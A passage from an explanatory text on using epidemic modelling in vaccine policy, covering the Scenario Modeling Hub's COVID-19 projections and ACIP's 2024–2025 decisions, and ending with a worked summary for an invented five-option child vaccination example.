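The actual epidemic differed from the projections, but Loo and colleagues call the benefit of vaccination robust because it held at both rates of immune escape. WHO recommends this kind of qualitative test, but this one varied only the rate of immune escape. All the scenarios set the vaccine's effectiveness against hospitalisation at 75% at the time of vaccination.

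The projections also covered only hospitalisations and deaths. To judge value for money, a committee would need to know how many more people would get vaccinated under a universal recommendation. If 20 million more did, for example, it would take about 700 vaccinations to avert one hospitalisation.

The Hub first published the projections in June 2024 to inform that month's meeting of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), according to KION. ACIP, which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), kept the recommendation universal that year. In September 2025, the month the paper came out, ACIP instead recommended that everyone aged six months or over decide individually with a clinician, and noted that people at high risk benefit most. The CDC adopted this in October, according to Drug Topics (2026).

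Individual decision-making was not one of the three modelled policies. Its effect depends on how many people in each group still get vaccinated. If most older people get vaccinated and few others do, the result might be close to that of the high-risk policy, but if many older people also stay unvaccinated, it could be worse. The committee would have needed an estimate of uptake to compare its choice with the policies in the table.

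The choice alone doesn't show whether the members relied on the projections, which is a good reason to follow WHO's advice that committees record how modelling shaped a recommendation. The Hub has since extended its list of options in *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination* (2026), which combines the two eligibility rules with two start dates so that a committee can also consider vaccinating earlier.

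### A summary for the five-option example

The committee has to choose now, so a summary needs to identify C as the option with the highest average net benefit, not just state that "results are uncertain and more research is needed". Calling C "the optimal strategy" would overstate the result, because C is only the best of the listed options at certain thresholds. In the summary below, the funder and the reason for the dropped option are invented, like the rest of the example.

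> The committee must choose one vaccination programme for children, or none. We compared no vaccination with the older vaccine (A), the older vaccine plus a booster (B), the newer vaccine (C), the newer vaccine plus a booster (D) and the newer vaccine on a late schedule (E). We left out a catch-up campaign because clinics lack the staff to run one. At £25,000 per QALY, C has the highest average net benefit, £3.75 million, followed by A with £3.0 million. C costs £3.0 million more than A and gains 150 more QALYs, or £20,000 per extra QALY. A is the best choice between £10,000 and £20,000 per QALY, and D is the best above £50,000. We examined uncertainty only for A and C. A was better in two of three equally likely cases, but by a small margin, so the expected loss from choosing C is £0.33 million, compared with £1.08 million from choosing A. We counted health service costs and children's health,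 but not parents' lost work or any illness the newer vaccine might cause later in life. If such illness reduced C's health gain by more than 30 QALYs, A would be better than C. The health ministry paid for this study, and no vaccine manufacturer took part.
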